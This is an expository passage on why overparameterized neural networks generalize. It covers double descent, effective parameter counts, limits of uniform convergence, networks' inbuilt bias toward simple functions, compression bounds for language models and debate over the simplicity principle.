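They call this shape double descent. One of their experiments used a network with a single hidden layer and 4,000 images of handwritten digits. Fitting ten outputs for each image takes about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units, and the threshold appeared at that size. Another experiment fitted sums of randomly chosen waves to 10,000 digit images. With 10,000 waves, the fitted rule was no better than guessing, but with more waves it improved until it was better than the best small model. The Gaussian kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many waves, did better than the rule fitted with any finite number of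 waves.

Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. In the experiment with waves, Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is one training example with a target of 2, and k features that all equal 1 for that example. Any weights that add up to 2 will fit. Giving every feature the weight 2/k minimizes the sum of squares at 4/k, which is 4 for one feature and 0.04 for a hundred. A larger class contains all the fits of the smaller one, so its smallest sum of squares can't be higher.

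Small weights generally mean a smoother curve. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with sums of ReLUs, the curve with 4,000 features looked smoother than the one with 40, and the scaled size of its weights was 159 instead of 695. They describe choosing the smoothest perfect fit as a form of Occam's razor, according to which "the simplest explanation compatible with the observations should be preferred". On this version of the razor, a learner may need an enormous class of functions to find the simplest rule, whereas counting parameters would suggest using a small class.

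Double descent is less common in practice than its fame suggests. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the test error of real image networks usually fell steadily as they grew, and that the peak appeared when the researchers added false labels. Many networks also never reach the threshold at which they fit their training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues estimate that reaching it on ImageNet may take about a billion weights, more than many networks for that task have. They think the classical U-shaped curve describes such networks better.

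### Counting effective parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that in Belkin and colleagues' experiments without neural networks, the second descent comes from how they plotted the error. In an experiment with decision trees, for example, Belkin and colleagues first let a single tree have more and more leaves. When the tree could not grow further, they averaged more and more trees. Both steps add parameters, but with a fixed number of trees the error has a U or L shape as the trees grow, while with trees of a fixed size it falls and levels off as their number increases. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from one step to the other at a different point.

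In linear regression, adding features has a different effect once there are more features than examples, but the change is hard to see. The solution with the smallest weights is then the same as fitting one coefficient to each of n combinations of the features, where n is the number of examples. The method constructs these combinations without using the targets. Further features improve the combinations but do not add coefficients.

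Curth and colleagues then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. Many methods predict a new case by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is n, the number of training examples, times the sum of the squares of those weights, averaged over new cases. A method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 for k = 1 and 2,000 for k = 5. Suppose each fully grown tree in a forest predicts a new case by copying the label of one training example. A single tree then has 10,000 effective parameters. If 100 trees copy 100 different examples, each label has a weight of 0.01, and the forest has only 100 effective parameters, although it has 100 times as many leaves as one tree. The test errors for trees, boosting and linear regression form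 a U again when plotted against the effective number of parameters.

The same analysis suggests why statisticians had not noticed the second descent. Criteria such as AIC estimate the prediction error for new measurements at the old inputs, for example new timings of the same ten pendulums. Every curve that passes through all ten points has the same expected squared error there, 0.18 (twice the noise variance), so adding more parameters cannot reduce it.

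This reply helps a defender of the razor who gives up the raw parameter count, since an overly complex rule still predicts worse. It is less useful to someone who wants a guarantee, because the effective number of parameters depends on the training data and the new inputs. The learner therefore cannot fix it in advance, which structural risk minimization requires, and Curth and colleagues do not derive a risk bound from it. They also leave neural networks as an open question.

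Researchers disagree about what to count in neural networks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) counts the directions in which changing the weights would noticeably increase the training error. He reports that this number rises until the threshold and then falls, in an image network and in a linear model. Curth and colleagues argue that such a count cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall after the threshold.

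### When a guarantee for every rule fails

Vapnik's guarantee covers all the rules in a class at once (uniform convergence), so a smaller class should give a better guarantee. One way to save his approach would therefore be to count only the rules that training finds on data from a given source. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this restriction can fail to give a useful guarantee.

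Their simplest example is a linear classifier. In a version with convenient numbers, there are 1,000 training examples with labels +1 or −1. Each has one informative feature, whose sign always matches the label, and a million noise features, which are tiny random numbers unrelated to the label. The learner multiplies each example's features by its label and adds up the results to get the weights, which amounts to one step of gradient descent. The sign of the weighted sum of features then gives the label. For an example whose true label is +1, the sum is made up as follows:

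| Example | Informative feature | Noise features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | About 32 | About 36 |
| New | 4 | About 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| In the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | About −32 | About −28 |

The noise contributes 32 for a training example because the learner has added that example's noise to the weights. A new example's noise is almost uncorrelated with the weights, so the rule mislabels only about four new examples in 100,000. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the rule mislabels every example in it.

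The reversed set is as probable as the original one because the noise is symmetric. A guarantee with 95 percent confidence may fail on 5 percent of possible samples, so it must hold for both the sample and its reversal in at least 90 percent of cases. In nearly all of these cases, the rule learned from the sample has a true risk close to zero but an error of 100 percent on the reversed sample. The guarantee must therefore allow a gap of almost one between true risk and sample error, even though every rule it covers is excellent.

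Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The points lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each point was on. Its error rate was low and fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that large networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points.

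They also tested existing bounds based on margins and the size of the weights, the kinds of quantities that limit the capacity of support vector machines, by training a five-layer network on increasing numbers of handwritten digits. By their measurements, ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more examples.

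They state the proof's limits. It covers only guarantees that limit the gap in both directions, and in their example the error on the reversed sample is far above the true risk, which would not harm a learner. A guarantee that limited only how far the true risk can exceed the training error might not be affected, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided. The argument also does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization.

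These results strengthen Vapnik's first claim, that the number of parameters is the wrong quantity to control. Networks with the same number of weights predict well or badly depending on the labels, and larger networks often do better. But his explanation of why learning works does not carry over to these networks, which predict well even though the VC dimension of the class is too large for his bound to give any guarantee. The bound is still correct, because it covers every possible source of data, and a particular source may be much easier to learn from. Something other than the VC dimension of the class has to explain the networks' success.

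### An inbuilt preference for simple functions

A revived form of the razor holds that a network can express almost any function but is strongly biased toward simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on functions small enough to study exhaustively. Each function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no, so there are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions. Their network had ten layers of 40 units and could express all of them.

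They first set the untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded the resulting function each time. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string of bits and applied a Lempel–Ziv measure, which, like the size of a compressed file, is low for strings with repeated patterns. The probability of a function fell exponentially with its complexity.

This resembles Solomonoff's prior. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability of about 2^−K, every level of complexity receives roughly the same total weight. Suppose the learner sees 64 of the 128 outputs. A function unrelated to the true one fits them all with a probability of 2^−64, so the complicated functions together keep about that share of their weight. If the true function has a complexity of 30, it starts with a weight of very roughly 2^−37, keeps all of it,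 and outweighs them by a factor of about 100 million. If all functions had been equally probable at the start, the true one would have had a weight of 2^−128 and would have been one of 2^64 equally probable functions that fit the data.

Observing the preference cannot show that it causes good predictions, so Mingard and colleagues also weakened it. In networks whose units use the tanh function, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker preferences on 64 inputs from 1,000 random starting points and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the network with the weaker preference made far more mistakes and usually settled on functions more complicated than the true one. When the true function was very complicated, both did badly. Even the weaker preference gave the simplest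 functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity.

Multiplying these starting probabilities by how well functions of each complexity fit the data accurately predicted which functions the trained networks found. This suggests that the preference comes mostly from the network's design and less from gradient descent. In support, Wilson cites a more direct test, in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the data well. That network's predictions were competitive with those of networks trained in the ordinary way.

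The experiment has two weaknesses as a defence of simplicity. First, the Lempel–Ziv score depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, so, like any code, it depends on the choice of description, although Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. Second, their explanation needs structured data as well as the preference for simple functions, since by the no-free-lunch theorems all these learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible function.

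According to Wilson, Micah Goldblum and colleagues showed in 2024 that neural networks, especially the large transformers behind language models, tend toward functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, those that a short program can produce, and that real-world data also tend to have low complexity. They also found that larger language models generate text of lower complexity than smaller ones. If they are right, one network can do well on many kinds of problem because its tendency toward low complexity matches a common feature of the data.

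### Soft preferences in a flexible class

Based on these results, Wilson recommends that a learner allow every rule but have "a soft preference for simpler solutions", instead of excluding complicated rules. His example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty that grows with the power of x, much like the pendulum polynomials whose higher coefficients had narrow priors. With such a penalty, a polynomial of degree 150 follows a simple curve closely when the data are simple, and can still fit pure noise exactly. In a comparison on three problems with various amounts of data, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 predicted at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalised polynomial of the same degree.

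He argues that networks that can memorise random labels and still predict well are not mysterious, and that theorists have had the tools to explain them for decades, namely the bound for a rule of b bits and its PAC-Bayesian relatives. These bounds depend on the description of the rule the learner has chosen, not on the capacity of the whole class. He adds that larger networks often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones.

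With 50,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the simple formula keeps the gap to 0.10 only if the rule takes no more than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, which is less than a thousandth of a bit for each weight in Zhang's Inception network. Storing random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and the formula then allows a gap above 1. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the VC dimension could not do.

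Researchers have come close to the required compression. Wilson reports a 2022 result that guarantees, with at least 95 percent confidence, an error of no more than 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) cites a 2022 error bound of 40.9 percent for a network on ImageNet, where random guessing would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time. But such bounds apply only to networks that the researchers compressed or trained in a special way to make them compressible. They show that some good network has a short description, but they don't explain why the ordinary network predicts well.

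It is unclear whether this is a rival to Vapnik's theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that Wilson's main bound is essentially structural risk minimization with weights based on description length. Vapnik could accept it without changing his mathematics, but he would have to stop using the network's VC dimension to set the penalty in the bound.

### Compression bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-trivial guarantees about their performance on new text, for models with over 800 million parameters. The guarantees were better for larger models because those models found more compressed representations of the data. The paper concludes from this that larger models are not merely better at repeating their training text.

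Those bounds treated whole documents as the independent examples, because the words within a document depend on one another. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bounds required compressing the models drastically. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), this compression, by a factor of more than 100, cripples the model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) notes that the compressed models produced ungrammatical text. It therefore counts each token as an example, keeping the preceding text fixed, and obtains useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers new tokens in contexts like those already seen but not new documents.

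*Requential Coding* (2026) shortens the code further by basing it on training data that a model generates itself, and turns the code's length into a PAC-Bayesian bound. For models of different sizes trained once on the same two billion tokens, both the bound and the test loss improved with model size. Bounds from the usual method, which rounds the weights after training, were competitive only for small models trained for too long. The bound and the test loss also improved with model size when each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier work had predicted that trend with a non-rigorous calculation.

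*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to models that receive further training on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone who has the original model can reconstruct the new one from the changes to the original model's weights, so the bound counts only the bits in those changes. A model therefore counts as simple if it is close to the original, even if the original has billions of weights and is not simple in the ordinary sense. As with Shalizi's very long programs, the guarantee is still valid because the original model was fixed before the new data came in.

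### Where a preference for simplicity does not help

A network's preference for simple functions can also be the wrong one. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues argue that it "is not universally useful". According to a summary by Sterkenburg and colleagues, the preference comes from the ReLU, a small function inside each unit, and networks that use it are nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of measurements. The forest-cover data are a table of this kind. If changing that function can alter the preference, then simplicity is a design choice that suits some problems, and a learner who insists on it everywhere will do worse on others.

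Simple rules can also fail when conditions change. Suppose every ship in a collection of photographs is on blue water. A rule based on the color blue will correctly classify the training images and new images from the same collection, but will fail on a ship in dry dock. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so researchers should distrust such solutions. Its method first trains a small, low-capacity network to detect whether the data contain such a shortcut. This objection weakens the idea that a simple rule is more likely to have captured what makes something a ship, but it does not affect Vapnik's theorem or the compression bounds, because they all assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

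### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues, writing in August 2026, argue that the revived razor is a different principle from the one that learning theory supports. Vapnik's theorems concern the capacity of a class, whereas the new accounts call an individual rule simple because it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting any such property of a single rule with good prediction, and they suspect that the familiar word "simple" makes an assumption look like an established principle.

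Wilson would presumably answer that the compression bounds are such theorems. But these bounds hold for any prior, including one that favours ugly rules, and they are small only if the rules that fit the data happen to be short under the chosen prior. The theorem is valid, but the success of the prediction depends on a fact about the data. The researchers who obtained the 16.6 percent bound appeal to the large amount of structure in real data sets, and Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this is the kind of assumption that needs explaining.

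They consider several explanations. One is that the world is simple, the view Vapnik rejects. They find this hard to believe as a general claim, and add that the success of networks cannot be both evidence for it and what it explains. Another explanation is that people make data simple by how they choose, sort and label it. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, for instance, belongs to exactly one of ten categories that somebody picked because they are easy to tell apart. This is less plausible for internet text, which nobody arranged for the purpose.

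The remaining option is to study one kind of data at a time instead of seeking a general principle. Robert Batterman and James Woodward did this for images in 2025. They argue that natural images have a special statistical structure, with correlations among many pixels at once and similar patterns at different scales, and that deep networks succeed because they are good at finding it. They leave open whether other kinds of data share this structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that Batterman and Woodward would call a preference for this structure a preference for simplicity.
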